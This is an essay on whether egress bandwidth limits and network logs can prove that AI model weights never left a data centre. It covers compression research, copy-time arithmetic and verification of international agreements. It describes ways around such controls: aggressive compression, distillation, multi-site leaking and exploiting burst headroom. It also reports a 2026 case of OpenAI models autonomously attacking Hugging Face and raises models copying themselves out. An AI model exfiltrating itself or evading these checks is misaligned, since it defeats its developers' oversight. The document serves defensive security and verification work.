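# Egress bandwidth limits and network logs as evidence that model weights never left

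## What does it mean to show that a model's weights never left a facility?

A company that trains an advanced AI model keeps the finished model as a very large file on computers in a data centre. The company, or the government behind it, may promise that nobody has sent a copy to another firm, another country or a second, undeclared site. One proposed source of evidence for that promise is the facility's network connection. If the owner caps and records the data that goes out, and the total is less than any usable copy of the file would need, then no full copy left over that connection.

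In late September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to gain illegal access to their models, as Alper reported for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. The public knows of few actual thefts. But even a complete answer about known attempts would leave open whether an attempt the company never noticed had succeeded.

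For a short time, American export rules restricted where some companies could keep certain AI models. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes a January 2025 rule that required a licence to export closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text from BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, allowed certain approved data-centre operators to store or transfer such models only at facilities in listed countries. The government later withdrew the rule. If it had stayed in force, those operators might have had to show that model weights had not gone to facilities outside those countries.

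Showing that a model's weights never left a facility is hard because copying a file leaves the original in place. An inspector who finds the model on the owner's disks on Monday and again on Friday still cannot tell whether there is another copy elsewhere, and cannot search the world for one. But the inspector may be able to monitor the facility's boundary. If everything that crossed it contained too little data in total to include the model, the inspector can conclude that the model did not leave, without searching for copies elsewhere.

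The argument needs a starting date as well as a boundary, since models sometimes move for legitimate reasons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check each other's compliance, notes that a training cluster's main output at the end of a run is the finished model. In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Ryan Greenblatt raises the possibility of training a model in one data centre and then physically moving it to another. The owner therefore has to declare which copies exist and where, because a meter at one building gives no information about copies made before metering began.

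The claim also doesn't cover everything of value in a model. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation, in which rivals train a smaller model on the prompts and answers of a stronger one. They can do this without access to the stronger model's weights. An owner could therefore correctly show that no copy of the weights had left, even though a rival had reproduced a good part of what the model can do.

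### Weights and the size of the file

A language model is a long calculation with a fixed design, called the architecture, and many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, computers run the calculation on a large body of data and adjust the parameters to improve the outputs. The final parameter values are the model's weights. Engineers distinguish weights from biases, another kind of parameter, but in discussions of theft "weights" means all the parameters. Running the finished model to answer a question is called inference. Inference uses the weights without changing them and produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. There are about four tokens for every three words.

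The policy research organisation RAND (2024) focused its report on AI security on model weights because whoever holds them can run the model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but someone with a stolen copy needs only the computing power for inference and the architecture, which they may be able to work out from the weights. An engineer could memorise the architecture, but the weights are far too big for that, and RAND expected their size to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. This reasoning doesn't apply to open-weight models, because their developers have already published the weights. Anyone can run these models on their own hardware and strip out the safeguards, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains.

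The size of the file is simple to work out:

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A byte is eight bits, each a 0 or 1. A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte (TB), which is 1 trillion bytes or 1,000 gigabytes (GB). The same model takes 2 TB if developers store each parameter more precisely, in two bytes, and 0.5 TB if they use half a byte. All the parameters count, even in "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only a fraction of them for any one token. These sizes don't account for any further compression by a thief.

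The parameter counts of the leading closed models are mostly secret, but Elon Musk has given figures for two Grok models. The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals* reports his figure of 2.1 trillion for Grok 4.7. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reports his figure of 6 trillion for Grok 5, double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4. Both figures are announcements by a founder who had products to sell.

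For the other companies, there are only outside estimates. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from its factual knowledge, since a model can store only so many facts per parameter. Li asked models 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity, fitted a line relating score to size for 93 open-weight models of known size, and used that line to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 1.6 trillion parameters, with a range from 0.5 to 5.1 trillion.

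Even that range may be too narrow. An earlier version of the paper put Opus 4.6 at 5.3 trillion parameters and GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence, two researchers who reran the code, found that it rounded negative scores up to zero, although the paper stated otherwise. Small models guess wrongly more often, so the rounding raised their scores, which flattened the line and increased the estimates for the best models. When they removed the rounding and the 9% or so of questions they found ambiguous or wrong, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to around 1.5 trillion. They did not believe that number either, and took the size of the change as a sign of trouble with the method. Li's range for Grok 3 and Grok 4 also lies below the 3 trillion that Musk's remarks imply. The older method, which estimates size from a model's speed and price, is imprecise too. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models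 have become much smaller* used it to guess that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had about 400 billion parameters, and warned that a similar estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

The table turns some of these counts into file sizes. DeepSeek V4 Pro is there as an anchor, because its weights are public.

| Model | Parameters | Basis | File at half a byte each | At one byte | At two bytes |
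|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | Known count, in Benjamin and Lawrence | 0.8 TB | 1.6 TB | 3.2 TB |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5–5.1 trillion | Estimate by Li | 0.25–2.6 TB | 0.5–5.1 TB | 1–10.2 TB |
| Grok 4.7 | 2.1 trillion | Musk, in The Standard | 1.05 TB | 2.1 TB | 4.2 TB |
| Grok 5 | 6 trillion | Musk, in IBTimes UK | 3 TB | 6 TB | 12 TB |

People who work on the problem use similar figures. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell, Henniger and colleagues) assumes about 1 TB for a frontier model. A reader replied with a range of 1 to 10 TB and pointed out that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contains the phrase "multi-terabyte model weights".

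Overestimating the size of the weights file is a much more serious error than underestimating it, because a copy might have fitted inside traffic that seemed too small to hold it. An underestimate only makes the evidence look weaker than it is. An outside inspector should therefore use a low estimate of the file's size, and should be slow to accept the owner's own figure, because an owner with something to hide would gain by overstating it.

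### Egress, limits and logs

Egress is data leaving a facility, or leaving a protected part of the network inside it. A facility that serves customers always has some, because it has to send them the model's answers.

Engineers quote network speeds in bits per second and file sizes in bytes, which are eight bits each. A 1 gigabit per second line therefore carries at most 125 megabytes per second. Comparing a bandwidth cap in bits with a file size in bytes without converting gives a result that is wrong by a factor of eight.

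An owner can cap the speed of egress or the total. Rinberg and colleagues give an example of a cap on the total. If a single wire allows 100 GB out per day, an attacker with full control of the chip at the other end still cannot get more than that out in a day. A speed cap of about 9.3 megabits per second permits the same daily total but spreads it over 24 hours, whereas under the daily cap alone, all 100 GB could go out in minutes over a fast line. The total that a speed cap permits depends on the period, and over 30 days this one lets through 3 TB. Greenblatt would use both kinds of cap. Several independent devices would count total uploads, and the cables themselves would be too slow to carry the whole model out quickly if the counting failed.

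A limit lets the owner claim that no more than a certain amount *could* have left, while a log lets the owner claim that no more than a certain amount *did* leave. The simplest such log is a flow log, which lists who sent how many bytes to whom and when, without the content. Suppose the limit over 30 days is the 3 TB just mentioned and the log for the same days adds up to 400 GB. If the model's smallest useful copy (the most compressed form from which someone could restore nearly the same ability) is 1 TB, the limit alone would have allowed a full copy to leave, but the log rules that out if it is true and complete. However, the limit works in advance and doesn't require anyone to read anything, whereas the log can only describe a period that is over.

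Neither the limit nor the log depends on recognising weights in transit. This helps because, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns, an operator could encode the real model in outputs that look benign. An inspector who only counts outbound bytes can treat every one as though it might belong to the model.

### Who might move a copy

Four parties could do it: an outside intruder, an insider, the AI system itself, or the owner acting deliberately.

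The intruder might be a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service, and Khanna's letters concern this kind of threat. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Insiders are employees or contractors with legitimate access, and they may not need the network to take the weights. Greenblatt gives the example of a person carrying the weights out on a thumb drive, which an upload limit would not stop.

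The AI system belongs on the list because a model that can operate computers might try to copy itself out against its developer's wishes. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an autonomous attack on its infrastructure, and that OpenAI then disclosed that its own models had carried it out. Breaking into another company differs from removing one's own weights, but the attack makes that possibility hard to dismiss. Greenblatt designed his limit to hold even if an attacker has taken over every inference server, and that attacker could be a misbehaving model as well as a human hacker.

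When the threat is an intruder, an insider or a misbehaving model, the owner and the inspector share an interest in preventing and detecting theft. The owner loses most from a theft, so it has good reason to measure traffic in the right place, keep accurate logs and investigate odd readings. The inspector can therefore focus on how competently the owner guards the weights. This shared interest weakens once a theft has happened, since a company that finds its weights gone might prefer to keep quiet because of how customers, investors and regulators might react.

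Most of the vocabulary for judging such a guard comes from RAND. After interviewing 32 experts, its researchers sorted attackers into five categories by resources and skill, estimated which methods of theft each category could carry out, and set five security levels for AI companies to measure themselves against. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states, and a separate SL5 standard now builds on it. The levels measure how well an owner defends against thieves and don't test whether the owner keeps its word.

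An owner who moves the weights on purpose breaks this arrangement. The owner might want to sell them, or a state might want to run the model at a site that its treaty partners cannot see. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that attempts to cheat would come from well-resourced states, and they define verification as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules. They want the weights to stay in place because inspectors must know about every running copy to verify an agreement about how countries use a model. They suggest security strong enough to stop the weights leaving a data centre, followed by close monitoring of that data centre. An insider acting with management's quiet approval also counts as the owner moving the weights, regardless of what the log-in records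 suggest.

Researchers on verification usually call the owner the prover and the inspector the verifier. Much of their work concerns a related question: what the chips inside have been computing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the verifier record all traffic in and out of a data centre, so that the prover can later show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested caps on traffic between groups of chips that were low enough to block large training runs while letting inference continue. They treat egress controls against theft as a separate use, though they expect work on either to help the other. The two uses share much of the same equipment but differ in whom the verifier has to doubt.

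The log that showed 400 GB in a month is weaker evidence when the owner is the suspect. If the owner fears thieves, its own security staff rely on the log, and a false entry would hurt the owner before anyone else. A suspected owner, however, produced the log itself, chose where to put the meter, holds the administrator passwords and knows how many cables enter the building. The inspector can do the same subtraction in both cases, but with a suspect's log also needs some independent reason to believe that the 400 GB figure is correct and that there was no other cable.

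## What can a count of outbound bytes prove, and how long would a full copy take?

If the total data that has left a facility since its owner began creating a model is less than the size of the smallest useful copy, no full copy left over the metered links. For example, 400 GB of recorded traffic cannot contain a 1 TB copy.

The rule comes from counting possible messages. A message of r bits can take 2^r different forms, so whoever receives it can tell apart at most 2^r different files. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, treat the weights as a random string of n bits. Someone who receives only r bits, with r smaller than n, can then reconstruct the whole string with a probability of at most

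2^r / 2^n = 2^(r − n)

If a message is 80 bits too short to encode a random string, the probability of recovering the whole string from it is less than one in 10^24. Real weights, however, can lose those 80 bits, or ten bytes, without noticeable effect, because the loss would affect only about ten of a model's trillion parameters. To show that the weights never left, the traffic therefore has to be smaller than the smallest useful copy, not just smaller than the file on the owner's disks.

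### The premises, and when the proof lapses

The conclusion requires that every link out of the facility has a meter, that the meters count correctly and nobody has altered the result, that the count starts early enough, and that the inspector's figure for the smallest useful copy is not too high. A meter that includes packet headers and repeated packets overstates the total, which only makes the conclusion harder to reach. But a forgotten cable or a start date a month too late can make the conclusion false.

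The count of outbound bytes should start before training ends. Training changes the parameters gradually, and developers save the weights at intervals, so a version from the last week of training is nearly as good as the finished model. The proposal from Redwood Research allows free movement in and out while the data centre is under construction and restricts it once training starts.

If the developer made the model by training an older one further, the count has to start from the older model's training. Suppose a copy of the older model left in March and the new model was ready in June. The recipient needs only the differences between the two, which may be far smaller than a full copy. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that models write, describes the same effect, in which two parties who share a model need to send only what that model would not have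 produced anyway. If the older model is open-weight, it is already available to everyone, so no start date is early enough and the smallest useful copy is the differences alone.

The proof also gets weaker over time, because ordinary traffic keeps adding to the total. A facility that sends out 400 GB every 30 days passes 1 TB, the size of the copy, after 75 days. From then on, the count can't rule out that the permitted traffic included a copy. Resetting the count each quarter doesn't help, because someone could have sent half the weights in one quarter and half in the next.

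The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. It requires a physical cap on traffic out of a weight enclave, the isolated part of the network where systems with direct access to the weights run. The cap is meant to work even if nobody detects an attempt to steal the weights, but this relies on the assumption that the models are substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Where they aren't, the standard calls for other controls.

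The count still has some use after it can no longer prove that the weights stayed inside. Over a year, the facility in the example would send out about 4.9 TB, so copying out 1 TB of weights would have taken about a fifth of its outbound traffic. In the Redwood Research proposal, Greenblatt argues that an attacker would find it hard to take over a large share of the traffic for a long time without being noticed. This gives some reassurance to an owner worried about theft, but much less to an inspector who suspects the owner, because the owner controls all of the traffic and doesn't need to hide from its own security team.

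### How long a copy takes

The same quantities give the time that a copy needs:

time = copy size / (rate × share of traffic the mover can use)

Dividing the size in bits by the rate in bits per second gives the copy time in seconds. A 1 TB copy is 8 trillion bits, so it takes 8,000 seconds over a 1 gigabit per second link at full use.

| Outbound rate | Time for 1 TB at full use |
|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 80 seconds |
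| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days |

A 5 TB copy takes five times as long in every row. Someone who can use only a tenth of the traffic to move the weights should be matched with the time one row down, because each rate is a tenth of the one above it. If total traffic is 1 Mbit/s, they would need about two and a half years to copy 1 TB.

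The share of outbound bandwidth to assume for the copy depends on who is moving the weights. An intruder has to leave room for customers' traffic, or the service breaks down and someone investigates. The owner's security team can therefore assume a share below one, although it has to guess the number. Only a share of one gives a guaranteed minimum copy time, and an inspector who suspects the owner should use it, because the owner can turn customers away for as long as the copy takes.

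### Compression and the smallest useful copy

So far the copy has been 1 TB, but whoever moves the weights can compress them first. Engineers routinely do this to make models cheaper to run, using quantisation, which rounds each parameter so that it takes up fewer bits. Models commonly start at 16 bits per parameter. *ShamAN-Q* (Mei, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes 4 bits as well established and 2 bits as maturing. Going below 1 bit per parameter requires describing whole blocks of parameters together, because a parameter rounded on its own still needs at least 1 bit.

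Kim (2026), in *NariQ*, compressed Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, to 2.5 bits per parameter with no clear loss. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, the 2.5-bit version solved 46 and the 16-bit original solved 44. At 2 bits the model solved 33, and its score on AIME, a set of competition maths problems, fell from 97.7% to 86.0%. Each DeepSWE task got one attempt, so small differences in these counts mean little. Kim's company released the compressed files.

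Kim's compressed model can run as it is. Someone who only wants to move a model doesn't need the compressed file to run, and can accept a slow and expensive restoration after the transfer. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how small the file could get on that assumption. They compressed two small open models, restored them with some further training, and evaluated them on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

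| Model | Bits per parameter | Retraining | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | none | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 1 billion tokens | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 1 billion tokens | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 1 billion tokens | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | none | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 50 million tokens | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 50 million tokens | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 50 million tokens | 48.5 |

At 1.15 bits per weight, which Brown and colleagues describe as 16x compression, the smaller model lost only 1.6 points. The retraining alone can't explain the score, because a model with random weights got 25.6 after the same training, which is about what guessing gives. The compression is actually about 14x from 16-bit weights, and about 7x for an owner who already stores the weights at one byte each.

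MMLU probably also overstates how much of the model's ability remained after compression. The model's average prediction error (its log loss) on ordinary web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so it gave the correct next token about a third less probability. Kim found a similar gap between short tests and long ones in other groups' compressed versions of the 27-billion-parameter model. One 3-bit version scored within a point of the original on AIME but solved only 63% as many DeepSWE tasks.

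Qwen2-7B, the larger model, did much worse, with its score falling from 70.5 to 48.5 at 1.5 bits. But it got a twentieth as much retraining, so the experiment doesn't show whether it is harder to compress or just needed more retraining.

The most alarming figure in the paper is 160x compression for Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, but the compressed model's abilities were not tested. Brown and colleagues lacked the resources for full evaluations, so they measured the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights, which stayed very low down to 0.1 bits per parameter.

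Information theory gives a reason to doubt that such a copy would work. If weights were independent draws from a bell curve, a copy at R bits per parameter would have a squared error of at least 2^(−2R) of the weights' variance. Kim quotes this minimum for 2 bits, where it is about 6%, and notes that current codes come within about 10% of it. At 0.1 bits the minimum is 87%, so almost everything specific to the original weights would be gone. Real weights have some structure that a good method can exploit, so the minimum is not strict. Weights in a large model also tend to be small numbers, so even a bad copy can have a small absolute squared error. None of this sets a minimum for the copy's ability, because further training can restore some of what the compression destroyed.

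It's unclear what these results mean for a frontier model. The ability tests by Brown and colleagues stop at 7 billion parameters, and a model with a trillion has over a hundred times as many. Some of the largest models are also mixture-of-experts models, which don't seem especially easy to compress. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports that the MMLU score of one mixture-of-experts model, Mixtral 8x7B, fell from 67.9 to 42.8 with uniform 2-bit compression, and to 50.3 with the paper's own method.

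The amount of training matters too. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) gives the rise in a model's prediction error after compression as

rise = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c)

where D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of parameters, P is the number of bits per parameter, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. More training data makes compression more harmful, and more parameters make it less harmful. One possible explanation is that a model trained on more data packs more information into each weight, so there is less to spare. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) found the same pattern, and projected that low-bit compression might be a poor choice for models trained on 100 trillion tokens.

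This might suggest that frontier models, with their enormous training sets, would resist compression. I doubt

 it, because Qwen2-1.5B had 7 trillion training tokens, more than 4,600 for each parameter. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 100 trillion training tokens would have had 100 for each. If the pattern holds at that scale, the frontier model should lose less than the small one that Brown and colleagues compressed.

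The byte-count argument depends on a minimum size for a useful copy, which none of these papers establishes. A successful compression experiment shows only that a useful copy can be as small as the one the researchers made, and the methods keep improving. On a model with 0.6 billion parameters, Mei and colleagues needed about 0.8 bits per parameter to match the text prediction that NanoQuant, another method from 2026, achieved with 1 bit.

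Better compression methods developed later don't automatically invalidate an old proof, because whoever sent the file had to compress it first, using only methods that existed then. But a capable state may have had unpublished methods. Owners can also try to make their weights harder to compress. When Brown and colleagues tried this, the compressed size rose by only 3 to 10%.

Compressing the 1 TB file 16x shrinks it to 62.5 GB and cuts the copy time in the last row of the table from 93 days to 5.8. If the file holds a trillion parameters at one byte each, compressing them to 1.15 bits each shrinks it to 144 GB, which would take 13 days to copy. The count of 400 GB in a month ruled out a 1 TB copy, but it doesn't rule out either compressed copy, and 400 GB is enough to include the 62.5 GB one six times.

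### Three speeds of theft

Whether 5.8 days is long or short depends on how fast the defenders can react. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three speeds of theft. A fast theft is over before anyone can intervene. One that takes days or weeks gives the security team a chance to notice and cut the connection. If it takes months or years, the model may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it.

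A bandwidth cap prevents a fast copy. At 100 Gbit/s, a thief can copy out 1 TB of weights in 80 seconds, so even a perfect alarm is useless. At 10 Mbit/s, the same copy takes more than a week even if the thief uses the whole line, and the traffic is conspicuous throughout. A thief who uses only a small share of the line to avoid attention needs even longer.

The extra time helps only if someone is looking for signs of theft. If the chance of noticing the theft is p per day, the chance that a copy taking T days goes unnoticed is (1 − p)^T. With a 5% chance per day, a 93-day copy goes unnoticed less than 1% of the time, but a 5.8-day copy does so 74% of the time. With a 0.1% chance per day, the figure Brown and colleagues assume for a careful attacker, even the 93-day copy goes unnoticed about 90% of the time.

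A cap on outbound traffic works best when combined with a way to detect theft. Rinberg and colleagues consider a 1 TB model in a data centre with about 1 TB of traffic a day. They estimate that checking the model's answers for hidden data would raise the minimum time for an undetected theft from about one day to more than 200 days. Their estimate assumes that the logs are trustworthy and that the thief has no other way to get the weights out.

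An owner worried about theft can choose how long a full copy should take, then calculate the bandwidth limit from that. Thiergart and colleagues want the limit low enough to make theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", and leave the figure to each organisation. To make a 1 TB copy take two years, the limit would have to be about 127 kilobits per second, or about 8 kilobits per second if the data were compressed 16x.

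A slow leak matters less to a company than to an inspector, because a model loses market value when competitors release better ones but keeps its abilities. If an agreement limits who may run a model because of what it can do, a copy that took two years to leave is still a violation. The inspector also has to visit often enough. If a full copy takes 5.8 days at the cap and the inspector reads the logs once a month, the logs may show that a copy could have left, but by then nobody can get it back.

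### Partial copies

If a security team cuts the connection halfway through a transfer, the thief has only part of a copy. Brown and colleagues assume that this is worth far less than the whole. That seems right for half of a model's layers, since the calculation normally runs through all of them. But half the bytes can also hold a complete model of lower quality. Qwen2-1.5B still scored 48.4 on MMLU at 0.58 bits per parameter, half the size of the 1.15-bit version. Someone therefore has to decide how much ability a copy must keep to count as useful. An inspector who worries about one dangerous ability should use the size of the smallest copy that still has it, even if that copy does badly at everything else.

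A thief could also distil the model into a smaller one on the facility's own chips, then move the smaller model out. Greenblatt, in the Redwood Research proposal, thinks this would be very hard to do unnoticed because it would occupy many chips for a long time. The owner would not face that difficulty.

Some valuable secrets are so small that counting outbound bytes does not protect them. In a separate report on methods that make training more efficient, RAND notes that such secrets can leak through conversations or a visible screen.

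If a thief has to send the weights in pieces over several weeks, the owner can try to stop the pieces from fitting together. Redwood Research suggests regularly rearranging the weights in ways that leave the model's answers unchanged, so that a piece from Monday doesn't match a piece from Friday. If this worked, old traffic would no longer count towards a full copy, and the logs could prove for longer that no full copy had left. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could undo one such rearrangement and recover a useful layer with little effort, although recovering the whole model at once looked much harder. The method is useless against a dishonest owner, because the owner knows how it rearranged the weights.

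### Copying from several places at once

Limits on individual machines can add up to a high limit for the facility. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. For a 1 TB model, each server has to send only 100 MB. Even with a cap of 1 Mbit/s per server, they could send the whole copy in 13 minutes, so the cap has to apply to the combined traffic of all the servers.

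The same holds for separate buildings. Suppose an owner keeps the model at five sites, and each site's log shows that 400 GB has left since training began. The owner can truthfully report that less than 1 TB has left each site, but together the sites have sent 2 TB, which is enough for a full copy with a fifth coming from each. The inspector has to add up the traffic from every site that holds the weights, counted from the same start date, and compare the sum with the size of one copy. Ten sites capped at 1 Mbit/s each could send out 1 TB in 9.3 days, or a 16x compressed copy in 14 hours.

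Legitimate transfers between sites complicate the byte count. Thiergart and colleagues confine each weight enclave to a single facility and forbid direct network links between enclaves. Anything too large for the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. This keeps the owner's copying out of the byte count, although someone then has to track the media. If the owner instead sent a new model to another site over a metered link, that transfer alone would push the total above the size of a copy. The inspector would then need separate evidence that those bytes had gone only to the declared site.

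## How low can the limit be set while the facility still does its work?

A facility that serves customers cannot set its egress limit below the output those customers need. At 127 kilobits per second, copying out 1 TB takes two years, but the facility can send only about 8,000 tokens a second, at two bytes each. By October 2026, Google's APIs, which let other companies' software use its models, were handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). If only a tenth of those tokens were output, they would amount to about 53 million a second, more than 6,000 times what the limit allows.

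The lowest workable limit depends on how much output the model produces relative to its size. The byte count can rule out a full copy for years only if the model's total output over its working life is smaller than the smallest useful copy of its weights.

### Output over a model's lifetime

In the 2024 Redwood Research proposal, Greenblatt argued that the two quantities might be similar for a developer's most powerful model. A developer has to divide its money between training a model and running it. If it expected the model to process vastly more tokens in use than in training, it would probably benefit from spending more on training to get a better model. Greenblatt therefore expected the tokens in use to exceed the training tokens by a factor of 10 or 100 at most, and thought they might be fewer. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to train the most capable model with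 a given amount of computation, a model trains on about 20 tokens per parameter.

Suppose a model processes as many tokens in use as in training, and a tenth of them are output. The rest are mostly prompts, which the facility doesn't have to send back. The model then outputs two tokens per parameter over its life, or four bytes of text, while each parameter takes up about one byte. Compressing the text to a tenth of its size would reduce it to 0.4 bytes per parameter. That is smaller than the original weights file, but still larger than a copy of the weights compressed to 1.15 bits, or 0.14 bytes, per parameter.

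Greenblatt also worked through an example for GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. He assumed that GPT-4's weights would compress to 1 TB and that each later generation would be ten times larger, which gives GPT-6 a compressed size of 10^14 bytes, or 100 TB. He then imagined the model writing a short book of 100,000 tokens for every person on Earth:

8 × 10^9 people × 10^5 tokens = 8 × 10^14 tokens

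If each token compresses to 0.1 bits, which he called optimistic, the books take up 8 × 10^13 bits, or about 10 TB, a tenth the size of the weights.

He gave about a 25% chance that such a scheme could, relatively cheaply, force attackers to break the data centre's physical security to get the weights. He gave about a 60% chance that compressing output and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence even without a strong guarantee. He added that he was not a security expert and that the answer depended heavily on figures only the AI companies have.

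The guess about output looks good two years later. If a tenth of the 32 billion tokens that Google's APIs handle each minute are output, those APIs alone may write about 8.3 × 10^14 tokens in six months, or about as much as Greenblatt's 8 billion books. The guess about size looks much too high, because Grok 5 would take up only 6 TB at one byte per parameter. Even 10 TB of output would be enough to carry out all of its weights.

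This comparison is a harsh test of Greenblatt's argument, because Google's tokens come from many models and his argument concerned only the best one. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), described the cheaper Gemini Flash series as a "workhorse" in heavy demand. Greenblatt expected upload limits to work less well for such models, because developers train them to be cheap to run and then use them to generate far more tokens than the models have parameters. An expensive model with few users could still come close to his ratio.

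### How much text leaves now

Google's API figures give the clearest series. Google reported 7 billion tokens a minute for the third quarter of 2025, and its *Q1 2026 earnings call* gave 10 billion for the fourth quarter and 16 billion for the first quarter of 2026. The last two rows below come from Pichai and Rijo. The output column assumes that a tenth of the tokens are output, at two bytes each.

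| Quarter | Tokens per minute | Output per day, if a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 7 billion | 2.0 TB |
| Q4 2025 | 10 billion | 2.9 TB |
| Q1 2026 | 16 billion | 4.6 TB |
| Q2 2026 | 22 billion | 6.3 TB |
| Q3 2026 | 32 billion | 9.2 TB |

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a tenth of the tokens are output. If half were, the last row would be 46 TB. A reader gave the figure of a tenth in a reply to Rinberg's post *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, based on data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. A small output share also fits Rinberg's own rough survey of about 20 colleagues in AI safety, whose API calls and coding agents sent about 20 times as many bytes to the models as came back. But Google's count also leaves out the Gemini app, which has over a billion monthly users.

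Rinberg estimated that OpenAI produces 1 TB of text a day. At that rate, a limit just high enough to serve customers would let a full copy of a 1 TB model out in about a day. He started from OpenRouter's 7 trillion tokens a week in November 2025, or 1 trillion a day, and converted that to 500 GB at two bytes per token. He assumed half of that was output and guessed that OpenAI produces four times as much as OpenRouter. But a trillion tokens at two bytes each is 2 TB, which raises the estimate for OpenAI to 4 TB a day. Rinberg also thought that output was probably less than half of the total, and if it were one eighth, the corrected estimate would be 1 TB a day.

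The reader replied with a larger estimate of total output, but spread it over more sites. They estimated that Google produced about 7 TB a day across all its products in July 2025, or 700 GB per site if it had ten sites. They multiplied this by 16 to allow for growth over the following eight months, and settled on 1 to 10 TB per site per day. They also assumed that models are 1 to 10 TB, so sending out a full copy of the weights at that rate would again take about one day.

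Multiplying by 16 assumes that volume doubles every two months, as it had between May and July 2025. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* reports slower growth after that, from 980 trillion tokens a month in June to 1.3 quadrillion, a rise of about a third. The API volumes in the table grew 4.6-fold in a year. The Decoder also argues that such totals mostly reflect computing effort, so they are a poor guide to how much text anyone receives.

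Spreading the traffic over ten sites helps an owner who fears an intruder at one of them, since each site then needs only a tenth of the total limit. An inspector has to add up the traffic from all ten, so the split makes no difference to them. Google's estimated API output is 9.2 TB a day, which is equal to a 1 TB copy of the weights every 2.6 hours, so the combined byte count couldn't rule out that a copy had left.

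The limit also has to leave room for busy periods, and an intruder can use that spare room at other times. If customers use 1 TB a day and the limit is 1.5 TB, an intruder can send out 0.5 TB a day without displacing customer traffic, which is enough to move a 1 TB copy of the weights in two days. Rinberg suggested allowing short bursts above the usual rate while capping the total for the day. The owner could then set the cap close to what customers normally use.

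### Sending only the surprises

Text is easier to compress than weights, so an owner can lower the limit without cutting customers off. The best methods use a second, weaker language model, which the owner must be willing to lose because one copy of it sits outside the protected boundary. Greenblatt describes the process roughly as follows:

1. A customer's prompt arrives at an outer data centre, which gives it an identification number and passes it to the inner data centre, where the strong model runs.
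2. The strong model writes an answer.
3. A copy of the weaker model inside the boundary reads the answer one token at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next.
4. A method called arithmetic coding turns the answer into bits, using few bits for tokens that the weaker model expected and many for those it did not.
5. The bits cross the boundary. An identical copy of the weaker model in the outer data centre calculates the same probabilities, recovers the answer exactly and sends it to the customer.

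A token to which the weaker model gave probability p takes about −log2(p) bits to encode. One with a probability of 90% takes 0.15 bits, one with a probability of 50% takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.1% takes 10 bits. Without compression, every token needs about 16 bits.

In a small experiment for the Redwood Research proposal, Fabien Roger trained small models to imitate the answers of larger ones. The small models compressed these answers to less than 1 bit per token. The larger models always chose their most likely next token, which makes text more predictable than usual. Greenblatt still thought the method was unlikely to get below 0.1 bits per token without further measures, such as training the strong model to write more predictably.

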